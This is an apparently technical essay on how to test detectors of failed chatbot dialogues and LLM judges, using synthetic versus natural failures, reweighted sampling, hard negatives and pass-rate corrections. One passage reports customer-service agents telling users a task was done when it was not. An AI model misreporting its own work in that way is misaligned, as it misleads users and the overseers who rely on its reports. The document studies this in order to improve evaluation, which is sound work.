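
### ASAP hardly responds to the last reply

ASAP had the best balanced accuracy of the four detectors on both original sets, so that measure did not reveal its problem. One possible explanation is that ASAP judges a dialogue mainly by its history, meaning everything before the system's last reply, and gives little weight to the reply.

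The rewritten dialogues allow a fairly direct check because GPT-4 changed only the last reply. Together with the originals, they cover every combination of history and reply.

| Share of MultiWOZ dialogues flagged | History from an acceptable dialogue | History from a failed dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **ASAP** | | |
| Acceptable last reply | 2.7% (22 of 811) | 53% (10 of 19) |
| Failed last reply | 2.7% (14 of 524) | 48% (19 of 40) |
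| **Zephyr** | | |
| Acceptable last reply | 24% (198 of 811) | 5% (1 of 19) |
| Failed last reply | 89% (465 of 524) | 38% (15 of 40) |

ASAP flagged about half of the dialogues whose history came from a failed one and 2.7% of the others, whether or not the last reply was good. Zephyr's flags depended much more on the last reply.

The published comparison of paired dialogues supports this. ASAP's Jaccard index of 0.0166 on MultiWOZ implies that it labelled both versions correctly in 9 of the 543 pairs and both wrongly in at most two. In the other 532 or more pairs, it gave the good and bad replies the same label.

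A detector can catch natural failures this way if problems in a conversation tend to continue. A system that has misunderstood the user once may well do so again, and the user's last message, also part of the history, may complain or ask for something the system usually gets wrong. Training on natural dialogues would reward a model for learning such patterns. GPT-4's rewrites break these patterns by putting a useless reply at the end of a conversation that had been going well.

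The drop is more likely to come from what fine-tuned models learn from this training data than from ASAP's design, which feeds its satisfaction estimates for earlier turns into its estimate for the current one. Ye and colleagues found that on MultiWOZ and SGD, the text of the dialogue contributed more to ASAP's output than the sequence of estimates did. BERT doesn't use such a sequence, yet it shows a similar pattern once upsampling makes it flag any dialogues. With ten copies of each failure in training, it caught 7 of the 40 natural failures in MultiWOZ (17.5%) but only 28 of the 524 synthetic ones (5.3%), with false alarms on 2.3% of acceptable dialogues.

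The evidence is weaker on SGD. ASAP flagged 3.8% of the synthetic failures there and 2.2% of the acceptable originals, a difference that could be chance. Only 11 repaired dialogues are available for the comparison. ASAP may use the last reply when a natural system wrote it but fail on replies written in GPT-4's style.

### GPT-4's failures may be more obvious

Ignoring the last reply cannot explain why the LLMs improved so much. The most likely reason for their improvement is that GPT-4's bad replies are more blatant than natural ones. The annotators' filtering would have favoured blatant failures, and the overlap between the LLMs' prompts and GPT-4's instructions may also have helped the LLMs.

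The LLMs did little better than chance on the natural failures. Zephyr's recall on them was somewhat higher than its false-alarm rate on both benchmarks, but with so few failures, neither gap is large enough to rule out that it flagged dialogues regardless of whether they had failed.

Doctors call a similar problem the spectrum effect. The same test performs differently in different groups of patients, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* shows that a test can reach almost 100% accuracy on a sample of very sick and very healthy people but does worse on people near the boundary between sick and healthy, even if half of each sample has the disease. The mixed sets resemble the easier sample if GPT-4's failures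 are mostly blatant.

Studies of LLMs as error detectors in other fields also find that synthetic errors are easier to catch. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 LLMs reviewed code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, which other LLMs had produced while trying to write correct code, but only 9 of 504 bugs inserted by changing a single operator. They wrongly rejected the correct version about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%). Half the designs were buggy in both tests, so only the kind of bug can explain the difference. Mahmud suggests that an inserted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas an LLM's own bug sits inside code that it generated to look right.

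The gap can be much wider than that. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to mark the wrong words in long image captions. GPT-5.4 found 9% of the wrong words an LLM had produced while describing the image, and 61% of those another LLM had planted in a corrected caption. The planted errors were easier to find even though the researchers had removed those that a model could spot without seeing the image.

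Synthetic errors aren't always easy to detect, though. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) tested models that score chatbot replies for relevance. The best models rejected random replies and most automatically altered replies, but they accepted most of the irrelevant replies that people had written to fool them.

In the caption study, the models ranked almost the same on natural and planted errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for recall. All of them were general-purpose models given the same instructions, which may explain why their ranking held while the ranking on MultiWOZ and SGD reversed. The two general-purpose LLMs in the dialogue study also kept their order. Zephyr caught more failures than Mistral in all four comparisons, though by only three on the natural MultiWOZ failures and one on the natural SGD failures.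 The reversal was between a detector trained on natural failures and detectors with no training on the task. Synthetic failures may therefore be reasonable for ranking similar detectors but poor for choosing between a trained detector and a prompted one.

### Detectors do best on the failures they trained on

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports the cleanest version of the test, on software that looks for bugs. The researchers trained a model on programs into which they had inserted bugs, such as the use of a wrong variable. The model was close to perfect on a balanced test set, also with inserted bugs. They then changed the test set in two steps.

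First, they replaced the inserted bugs with real ones from GitHub and kept the set balanced. Recall fell by 56% and precision by 7%. Next, they added a large amount of correct code, so that bugs were as rare as in practice. Precision fell to 3%, while recall could not change because the bugs were the same. If they had made both changes at once, they would have seen that the detector was useless but not that it had two separate problems.

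Their detector and ASAP each did badly on the kind of failure it had not been trained on, which was natural bugs for their detector and synthetic failures for ASAP. ASAP's sharp drop in performance therefore does not by itself show that GPT-4's failures are unrealistic or that ASAP is a poor detector.

Work on chatbots that contradict themselves shows that failures from newer systems can be different in kind from those a detector was trained on. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) introduced a dataset of contradictions called DECODE. The best detectors reached 80.9% on its strict test and 84.7% on conversations between people and chatbots. But in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024), a detector trained on DECODE had low accuracy on contradictions that response-generation models produced. A detector trained on such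 contradictions did better, including on contradictions from models that were not in its training data.

However, training on synthetic errors can work. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on LLM-inserted errors to find false claims in scientific peer reviews. Among 1,161 real reviews, it caught all 20 genuine errors that annotators had found. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, which would mean about 250 false alarms alongside those 20 errors. Its performance changed little when a different LLM inserted the errors, so it was not simply recognising one model's style.

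### Noisy labels cannot explain the gap

A third explanation is that the natural labels are less reliable. Sun and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another less than those who labelled GPT-4's rewrites, so the original labels may well contain more mistakes, even allowing for the finer rating scale. If some of the 40 "failures" were really acceptable, even a perfect detector would seem to miss them.

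Labelling mistakes could explain the drop only if most of the failure labels were wrong. Suppose Zephyr catches genuine natural failures as often as synthetic ones (88.7%) and flags acceptable dialogues wrongly labelled as failures as often as other acceptable dialogues (24.4%). It would flag 15 of the 40 only if about 32 of the labels were wrong. On SGD, about 70 of the 76 would have to be wrong.

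ASAP's results also count against this. If 32 of the 40 were ordinary acceptable dialogues, ASAP should have flagged at most about nine, but it flagged 19. It could have reached 19 if the annotators repeatedly made the same mistake, such as giving low ratings to decent replies in conversations that had already gone badly. ASAP trained on ratings from the same project and could have learned that pattern, while the LLMs had only a written definition and two examples. Differences in what the two groups of annotators counted as a failure are therefore harder to rule out than random mistakes.

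### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Three cheap experiments would show how much each explanation contributes.

The simplest test is to run ASAP on the 116 natural failures in MultiWOZ and SGD with the last reply removed or replaced by an acceptable one from a similar dialogue. If ASAP still flags about as many as before, it is relying on the dialogue history. Using replies from the original datasets would also rule out GPT-4's style as the reason.

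To compare severity and labelling standards, new annotators could rate whether each reply failed and how badly, with natural failures, synthetic failures and acceptable dialogues mixed together and without being told which is which. If the LLMs catch natural and synthetic failures of the same severity equally often, GPT-4's failures are easier to catch because they are more blatant. If the new annotators consider many of the natural failures acceptable, the original labels are part of the problem.

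The third experiment would use the already labelled rewrites that Abolghasemi and colleagues left out because the label had not changed. In 86 dialogues across the two benchmarks, GPT-4 was told to repair a failed reply, but annotators still judged the result a failure. These replies are closer to natural failures because GPT-4 was not told to fail. If Zephyr misses most of them, its high recall on the other rewrites probably depends on how obvious the deliberate failures are. In another 404 dialogues, GPT-4 was told to write a bad reply, but annotators found the result acceptable. If Zephyr flags many of these, it is probably detecting how GPT-4 writes when told to fail rather than the failure itself.

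Saito and colleagues used ChatGPT dialogues in which users reported failures themselves. Using such failures would avoid both GPT-4's rewriting and outside judges. But those conversations are not about bookings, so any difference could also come from the topic.

### The weakness that the rewrites exposed

The counts do not support Abolghasemi and colleagues' description of the LLMs as more robust to an increase in dissatisfied dialogues. If a company's booking assistant began to fail twice as often in the same ways as before, nothing in these results suggests that ASAP's recall would fall. Replacing ASAP with Zephyr would probably make detection worse, since on the original MultiWOZ dialogues Zephyr caught four fewer failures and raised nine times as many false alarms.

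GPT-4's rewrites did expose a serious weakness in ASAP that reweighting the original dialogues would not have revealed. On MultiWOZ, ASAP caught 14 of 524 failures in which a conversation that had been going well suddenly ended in a useless reply. A broken booking tool could cause similar failures, and a company relying on ASAP could lose many customers before it detected the problem.

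## Ways to build a test set with more failures

Evaluators can raise the share of failures in a test set by having an LLM rewrite acceptable dialogues into failed ones, dropping acceptable cases, searching logs for likely failures, or fixing the ratio of failures to acceptable cases in advance. Fixed-ratio sets often include hard negatives, which are acceptable cases that closely resemble failures.

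| Method | What stays the same | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop or down-weight acceptable cases | The failures | A detector that looks accurate only because failures are rare | The set looks like better evidence about failures than it is |
| Search logs and weight the sample back | The real traffic, if the weights are right | Recall on natural failures | Without weights, recall mostly describes failures that are easy to search for |
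| Edit acceptable cases into failures | Everything except the edited part | Whether the detector responds to what makes the conversation fail | The edited failures may be unusually obvious or carry traces of editing |
| Fix the ratio and choose hard negatives | The failure share across detectors | Whether a detector confuses one problem with another | Precision applies only to that ratio and that mix of negatives |

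### Dropping acceptable cases

Opitz showed that down-weighting acceptable cases until both classes count equally turns accuracy into balanced accuracy. Randomly dropping acceptable cases until the classes are the same size gives the same score on average, but with more noise. The MultiWOZ test set has 40 failures and 811 acceptable turns. If an evaluator kept only 40 of the acceptable turns, Zephyr's expected score would still be 56.5%, but its standard error would rise from about 3.9 to 5.1 points. The evaluator would discard 771 labels without gaining any failures. Dropping cases makes sense only if running the detector on each one is expensive.

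### Searching logs for likely failures

If 1% of conversations fail, a team that labels conversations at random has to read about 100 to find one failure. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes the same problem in fraud detection and rare diseases. The usual remedy is to label more cases from groups where failures are likely, then weight the results to represent all the traffic.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, gives an example of the weights. Packages containing scripts made up 11.5% of the population but 40% of the sample, because the researchers wanted enough of them to study. Each sampled package with a script should count as 0.115/0.40, or about 0.29 of a package, and each package without one should count as about 1.48.

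The same method can estimate a detector's recall. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations, and a filter for complaints and requests for a human agent flags 2,000 of them. The company labels 400 of the flagged conversations and 600 of the rest, then runs its detector on all 1,000 labeled conversations.

| | Flagged by the filter | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
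| Labelled | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Failures found | 120 | 6 | 126 |
| Failures the detector caught | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Conversations each label represents | 5 | 163.3 | |
| Estimated failures in all traffic | 600 | 980 | 1,580 |
| Estimated failures the detector would catch | 500 | 163 | 663 |

Recall is 101/126, or 80%, without weights and 663/1,580, or about 42%, with them. Most failures are in conversations the filter didn't flag. Only 1% of unflagged conversations are failures, compared with 30% of flagged ones, but the unflagged group is 49 times as large. The detector catches five in six failures among flagged conversations but only one in six among the rest, perhaps because the filter and the detector respond to the same obvious complaints.

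The 42% estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the six failures outside the filter. Each of them stands for about 163 failures, while each failure inside the filter stands for five. If the detector had caught two of the six instead of one, the estimate would be 52%, and if it had caught none, 32%. Catching one more of the 120 failures inside the filter would raise it by only 0.3 percentage points.

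The number of failures outside the filter is also uncertain. Finding six failures in 600 conversations is consistent with a true rate of about 0.4% to 2.2%, or roughly 360 to 2,100 failures among the 98,000 conversations. Even if the detector catches one in six of them, its overall recall could be 58% at the low end of that range or 31% at the high end. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 11.5 points, and about 98% of its variance comes from the unflagged conversations.

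If the company had labeled 1,000 conversations chosen at random from all its traffic, it would have found only about 16 failures, but the standard error for overall recall would have been about 12.4 points, hardly worse than with the filter. The filter produced eight times as many failures to study and a good estimate of recall on the failures the filter flags, but it barely improved the estimate of overall recall.

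Moving labels to the unflagged conversations would help a little. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times how much its results vary. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists an approximate version among recent methods for testing LLMs. In this example, the rule would assign almost 890 of the 1,000 labels to unflagged conversations, but the standard error would still be about 10 points.

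A better filter could help much more. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a model that finds paragraphs about wages in records of a central bank's talks with firms. The researchers divided the paragraphs into ten groups by the model's predicted probability and drew 60 from each. Across 1,000 simulated repeats, the estimates of recall averaged 95%, the same as with random sampling, but their spread fell from 0.034 to 0.014. The model missed only 5% of the relevant paragraphs, so there were probably few relevant paragraphs in the groups where each labelled paragraph represented many others. A company whose detector misses most failures can't expect the same gain.

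Some labeled conversations need to be unflagged ones, because weighting cannot correct for failures that could not have been sampled. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates in LLMs, concentrates its sampling on failure-prone inputs but mixes in ordinary ones. If a tenth of the draws come from the ordinary distribution, no case can get a weight above ten. *Needle in a Haystack* instead adjusts its sampling after each batch of labels and proves that its estimates converge on the true value.

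A team that only wants to find failures and fix them doesn't need sampling weights. It can label the conversations most likely to have failed, as long as nobody reports a detector's recall on those conversations as its recall in deployment.

### Editing acceptable cases into failures

Abolghasemi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the last reply of each dialogue. This method builds on text-classifier studies from around 2020, most of which had people do the editing.

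Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. About half of the reviews were positive both before and after editing, so the balance of labels could not explain a change in accuracy.

| Accuracy on film reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
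|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based classifier, trained on originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Same classifier, trained on edited reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Same classifier, trained on both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT, trained on originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The simple classifier had learned to associate words such as "horror" with negative reviews. The workers left those words in place when they made a review positive, so the association no longer helped. BERT lost much less accuracy. But Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even careful human edits therefore left traces that a model could detect.

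Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked researchers who knew the material well to edit test cases from ten datasets in small ways that usually changed the correct answer. The edited versions of one case form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it gets every version right, including the original. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got both right in 77.8% of pairs. On a test of sentence structure, a strong parser was consistent on only 17.3% of the contrast sets.

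Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edited cases were harder for people too, or badly labelled. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so neither problem explains BERT's drop there. But on one reading-comprehension dataset, people's scores also fell, by 6.8 points.

They recommend editing without looking at a model's answers, since the edits would otherwise target that model's mistakes. They also want the edited cases to involve the same kinds of problems as the original test set. GPT-4 wrote its rewrites without seeing any detector's output, but the failures it wrote appear more blatant than natural ones, so the rewrites meet only the first recommendation.

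Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method that tests one ability at a time. It uses three kinds of test, which would look like this for a detector of failed bookings:

| CheckList test | What it checks | Possible use on booking dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with a known answer | The detector should flag a system that ignores a plain request |
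| Invariance | A change that should not affect the output | Replacing one hotel's name with another should not change the label |
| Directional expectation | A change that should move the output one way | Replacing a useful answer with a refusal should not lower the failure score |

CheckList's invariance and directional tests need no labels, so a company can run them on ordinary logs. CheckList reports a failure rate for each test instead of a single accuracy score, so a weakness that is rare in ordinary data remains visible. In one example, a BERT sentiment classifier was 92.7% accurate on its usual test set but failed on 74% of sentences where a negation was far from the praise it cancelled.

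*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) edited MultiWOZ conversations to test dialogue state trackers, which extract what the user wants, such as Chinese food in the city centre. The method changed the user's request and generated a new message to match, including requests that combined details rarely seen together in the data. The share of turns on which a tracker got every detail right fell by as much as 30.8 points, from 49.4% to 18.6%. Paraphrasing the original messages by machine translation lowered it by at most two points.

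The paraphrases are a useful control because they show that new wording alone did not cause the drop. A similar control could help explain the results with GPT-4's rewrites. GPT-4 could rephrase acceptable replies without making them less helpful, and annotators could confirm that they were still acceptable. If Zephyr flagged many more of the rephrased replies than of the originals, GPT-4's style would be part of the reason.

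### What a matched pair adds

If long conversations fail more often, a detector that flags every conversation with more than ten turns might catch 60% of natural failures and flag 20% of acceptable conversations, for a Youden's J of 0.4. That score looks like skill, although the detector only counts turns and ignores what was said. Adding more natural failures to the test set would make the estimate of J more precise, but it wouldn't show how the detector achieves that score.

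A matched pair exposes a detector that relies only on conversation length, because both versions have the same number of turns and so get the same label. On a set of such pairs, J equals the share of pairs with both labels right minus the share with both wrong. Any detector that ignores the edited part gets exactly one label right in each pair, so its J is zero.

But a cue that fails on matched pairs may still be useful in real use. Long conversations may be more likely to fail, and one bad reply may make another more likely. ASAP caught 19 of the 40 natural failures in MultiWOZ even though it labelled both versions correctly in only 9 of 543 pairs. Matched pairs therefore show what a detector relies on, but they don't measure how many natural failures it will catch.

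Doing well on the pairs doesn't prove that a detector is good either. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can write every relevant variation. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) adds that editors often follow simple patterns and change only some of the features that matter. Abolghasemi and colleagues print two examples of a good reply made bad, and in both the system admits that it doesn't know something. A detector that flagged every such admission would do well on similar pairs but miss a system that confidently books the wrong day.

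### Fixing the ratio and choosing hard negatives

A fixed ratio makes it easier to compare detectors for problems that are not equally common. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) used one in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of people who talk to AI companions. They tested detectors for 14 behaviours that can be signs of relying too heavily on an AI for emotional support, such as letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified. These behaviours appear in users' messages rather than in failed replies, but they pose the same testing problem. Annotators found at least one of them in 9.8% of 12,726 messages from 114 transcripts. The most common appeared in 4.8% of messages and the rarest in one message.

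Nguyen and colleagues used four negative cases per positive case for every behaviour, because otherwise a detector for a common behaviour could get a higher F1 than an equally good detector for a rare one. Half of the negatives showed none of the behaviours. The other half showed one of the 13 behaviours not being tested, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing that a message was emotional. They repeated the evaluation with the same positives and five non-overlapping samples of negatives, which improves the estimate of the false-alarm rate but not of recall.

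They tested three open LLMs, and a majority vote of the three, with several kinds of prompt. They counted a detector as satisfactory if its F1 on the behaviour was at least 0.70 and its macro-F1 was at least 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector met both criteria. No detector found a single case of the two rarest behaviours, one with five examples and the other with one. The best macro-F1 for these two was 0.444, which is what a detector that always answers "no" scores when 20% of cases are positive.

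The other seven rare behaviours were almost as easy to detect as the five common ones, with an average F1 of 0.701 compared with 0.718. This suggests that rarity itself explains little of the difference in difficulty once the ratio is the same.

The best scores are probably too optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 24 configurations for each behaviour using the same cases on which they report the scores. This matters most when there are few positive cases. One configuration had a perfect F1 of 1.0 for detecting users saying that the AI made them feel less alone. But every recall published for that behaviour is 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests that the test contained only two positive cases. Nguyen and colleagues caution that several of the high scores come from only a few users.

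They also warn against reading the precision figures as estimates for ordinary conversations. For each of four behaviours, the next table shows the precision of the configuration with the best F1, recalculated at the behaviour's share of all messages in the study and assuming that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Behaviour | Share of messages | Recall | Precision at 20% | Precision at natural share |
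|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life with the AI | 4.8% | 91% | 79% | 44% |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 3.6% | 79% | 63% | 20% |
| Trusts the AI's personal advice | 1.6% | 94% | 89% | 33% |
| Is distressed after a conflict with the AI | 0.2% | 78% | 78% | 3% |

The recalculated figures may be too low, because hard negatives make up half of the test's negatives but a much smaller part of ordinary conversation. For the "genuine companion" detector, only about 6% of the messages without that behaviour show one of the others. Its precision at the natural share would be about 66% if all its false alarms came from hard negatives, and 20% if hard and ordinary negatives caused false alarms equally often. Any study that uses hard negatives could narrow such a range by reporting a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of negative.

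### What to report

Anyone who publishes a score on such a test set should explain how they found or made the failures. If they searched logs, they should describe the filter and the weights, and report how many failures they found outside the filter. If they used edited cases, they should name the person or model that wrote them, include the instructions, and report how many edits the checkers rejected.

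The explanation should also cover unclear cases the researchers left out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded packages from its vulnerability count when its classifier gave uncertain results. A manual review of 50 such packages found real vulnerabilities in 22.

Readers also need the failure share before rebalancing and separate results for natural and synthetic failures. Precision should be given at the failure share expected in live traffic, or over a range of shares if that share is unknown. The table below does this for two detectors on the mixed MultiWOZ set, using the counts from the previous section. The last two rows use only natural failures.

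| | ASAP | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Natural failures caught | 19 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| GPT-4's failures caught | 14 of 524 | 465 of 524 |
| False alarms on original dialogues | 22 of 811 | 198 of 811 |
| Precision on the mixed set (40.5% failures) | 51% | 71% |
| Precision at the original share (4.7%) | 46% | 7% |
| Precision if 1% of live turns fail | 15% | 1.5% |

A team that saw only the precision on the mixed set would choose Zephyr and expect about 70% of its flags to be correct. If the team's live traffic resembled the original dialogues, about 7% of the flags would be correct.

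## LLM judges that accept bad answers

Zephyr wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the acceptable MultiWOZ dialogues. Many LLM judges have the opposite fault and accept nearly everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 LLMs for feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each item of feedback was valid. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code the student had not written. Of the 5,973 labelled items, 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid.

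Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones. If failure is the positive class, their false-alarm rate was below 4% and their recall was below 25%. The next table applies rates of exactly 4% and 25% to 1,000 items.

| | Judge flags it | Judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid (75) | 19 | 56 |
| Valid (925) | 37 | 888 |

This judge classifies 90.7% of the items correctly, while a judge that accepts everything would get 92.5% right. Only about a third of the items it flags are actually bad.

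Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback items (53.5%), but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other judge. Its Youden's J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the judge in the table, so it separates valid from invalid feedback much better. Its accuracy at this failure share would be only about 81%.

The judges also tended to miss the same items. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, and only about 2% were caught by every one.

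### What the errors do to a reported pass rate

If an assistant's true pass rate is θ, the judge accepts a fraction 1 − f of its good responses and 1 − r of its bad ones. The pass rate that developers usually report is therefore:

judged pass rate = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + Jθ

With r = 0.25 and f = 0.04, this is 0.75 + 0.21θ.

| True pass rate | Judged pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
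| 100% | 96.0% | −4.0 points |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | +1.9 |
| 80% | 91.8% | +11.8 |
| 50% | 85.5% | +35.5 |
| 0% | 75.0% | +75.0 |

When the assistant is good, with a true pass rate of 92.5%, the judge looks trustworthy because the bad responses it accepts nearly cancel out the good ones it rejects. The judge overstates the pass rate more as the assistant gets worse, and it would give a 75% pass rate to an assistant that always failed.

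Fiedler reports such inflation in tests on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 33.4% of the law questions correctly, but Mistral Large, which judged its reasoning without seeing the final answer, accepted 72.3%.

A raw pass rate close to the truth is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better judge by J, but at a true pass rate of 92.5%, its rates would give a judged pass rate of 81%, 11.5 points too low. At a true pass rate of 50%, its judged pass rate would be 65%, much closer to the true rate than the 85.5% in the table.

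With a J of 0.21, the judge also shrinks a ten-point difference between assistants to about two points. If human labelers would pass 90% of one assistant's responses and 80% of another's, the judge would pass 93.9% and 91.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a developer would need about 200 responses from each assistant with human labels, but about 2,400 with the judge's.

### Judges on conversations in 2026

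Jain and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside code feedback. Failed conversations may be easier to judge, because a booking system's failure is often plain from its reply, while a judge has to work out what a program does to reject bad advice about it. But a conversation can also fail in ways that no single reply shows, such as when the agent confirms a change it never made. The judges in the study are also old by now, with Gemini 2.5 among the newest.

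*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four LLM judges on conversations from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests and the final state of a database shows whether it handled them correctly. Li compared two agents on 155 tasks. All four judges' error rates depended on which agent they were judging, even for the same task and outcome. According to the database, one agent's success rate was nine points higher than the other's, but one judge reversed their ranking because the judge penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's score.

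LLM judges also struggle with failures that sound like successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, in which the agent told the customer that it had completed a task when it had not. These made up 616 of 1,730 failures. Five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, tried to tell them from real successes. No combination of judge and prompt had a ROC AUC above 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges gave higher scores to conversations with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had done the task.

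A simple word-based classifier trained on labelled conversations scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. With the same number of flags, it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. This fits the earlier result on natural failures in MultiWOZ, where the trained detector ASAP also did better than prompted LLMs. Advani picked out the false successes using word patterns in the closing message, which could favour a word-based classifier, but one trained without that message did almost as well.

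*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares the scores that people and two LLMs gave 242 telecom and retail conversations. One measure was whether the agent achieved the user's goal despite speech-recognition errors. In one group of telecom conversations, the main human annotator's average on this measure was 0.055, while GPT-5's was about 0.35, calculated from the published ratios. The other two human annotators averaged 0.074 and 0.112, so disagreement among people does not explain the gap.

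Some of the leniency comes from how a judge defines success. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) found that GPT-5 passed most conversations that the agent had escalated to a human, because it judged that the agent had tried everything it could. GPT-5's pass rates were up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's. Telling the judge when to count escalation as a failure might remove much of that difference.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three LLM judges on the safety of chatbot replies. Gemini flagged 9.7% of the replies to users in crisis as failures and Claude flagged 30.8% of the same replies, so at least one of them judged these replies poorly. If Claude's labels were all correct, Gemini caught at most 31% of the failures. If Gemini's labels were all correct, Claude wrongly flagged at least 23% of the acceptable replies.

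A low detection rate can also come from the software around the judge. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all of 100 simulated conversations in which human review found 23 distinct defects. They report this as a judge's recall of zero, but the check ignored the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. The judge had no category for most of these bugs, such as mistakes in the customer's cart, and usually filed them under "brand voice".

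### Votes, examples and regression

To compensate for unreliable individual judges, Jain and colleagues combined the votes of the 14 judges. When an item needed at least eight votes to be accepted, the panel caught only 19.2% of the 453 invalid items (about 87), because most judges accepted most of them. When four votes against an item were enough to reject it, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid items (about 140) and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

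The veto improved estimates of the pass rate more than it improved detection of failures. Its largest error on any of the six models' pass rates was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. Majority vote was also sensitive to missing answers. In 9.7% of cases, a judge's output did not match the required format, and before the researchers repaired most of these, majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points. The missing answers barely affected the veto. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a new panel would need its own human labels to set a threshold.

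Worked examples in the prompt can also make a judge stricter. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on edits to charts. With four examples, Gemini 3 Pro's rejection rate for bad edits rose from 64% to 84%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 70% to 83%. The rates for three weaker models changed by less than five points. These gains only help if the judge does not also start rejecting many more good edits. Examples do not guarantee a strict judge, since the judges of code feedback already had an example in their prompt, along with instructions to reason step by step.

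Finally, Jain and colleagues tried correcting the pass rates without changing the judges. They had 196 judged pass rates, one for each of the 14 judges on each of the 14 models. By the formula above, each rate depends on the model's true pass rate and the judge's two error rates. They used regression to find the 42 unknown values (14 true pass rates and 28 error rates) that best reproduce the 196 judged pass rates and stay close to the human labels where these exist.

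Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the judges' shared leniency looks the same as good feedback. With labels for one model, the regression matched the best vote. With labels for five models, the error fell to 1.2 points.

That last figure is only about one point better than a guess made without any judge. With five of the six labelled models used for calibration, only one is left to test on, so the "maximum" error is the error on a single model, averaged over the six ways of choosing it. The true pass rates were also close together, five of them between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model's pass rate equals the average of the other five would therefore give an average error of only about 2.3 points. The regression also corrects only the total, so it does not help anyone find the invalid items.

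### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With a single judge, the correction is one line of algebra. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. Solving the pass-rate formula for the true failure share gives:

true failure share = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge flags 25% of bad responses (r = 0.25) and 4% of good ones (f = 0.04). If it flags 82 of an assistant's 1,000 responses, the raw pass rate is 91.8%. The estimated failure share is (0.082 − 0.04)/(0.25 − 0.04), or 20%, so the corrected pass rate is 80%.

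The result depends heavily on rates estimated from human labels. The same 82 flags would mean a failure share of 26% if the judge's recall were 20%, but 16% if it were 30%. Estimating recall requires labelled failures, which are scarce. For Claude Opus 3, one of the six models in the code-feedback study, only 40 of 873 items were invalid. A recall of 25% estimated from 40 failures has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

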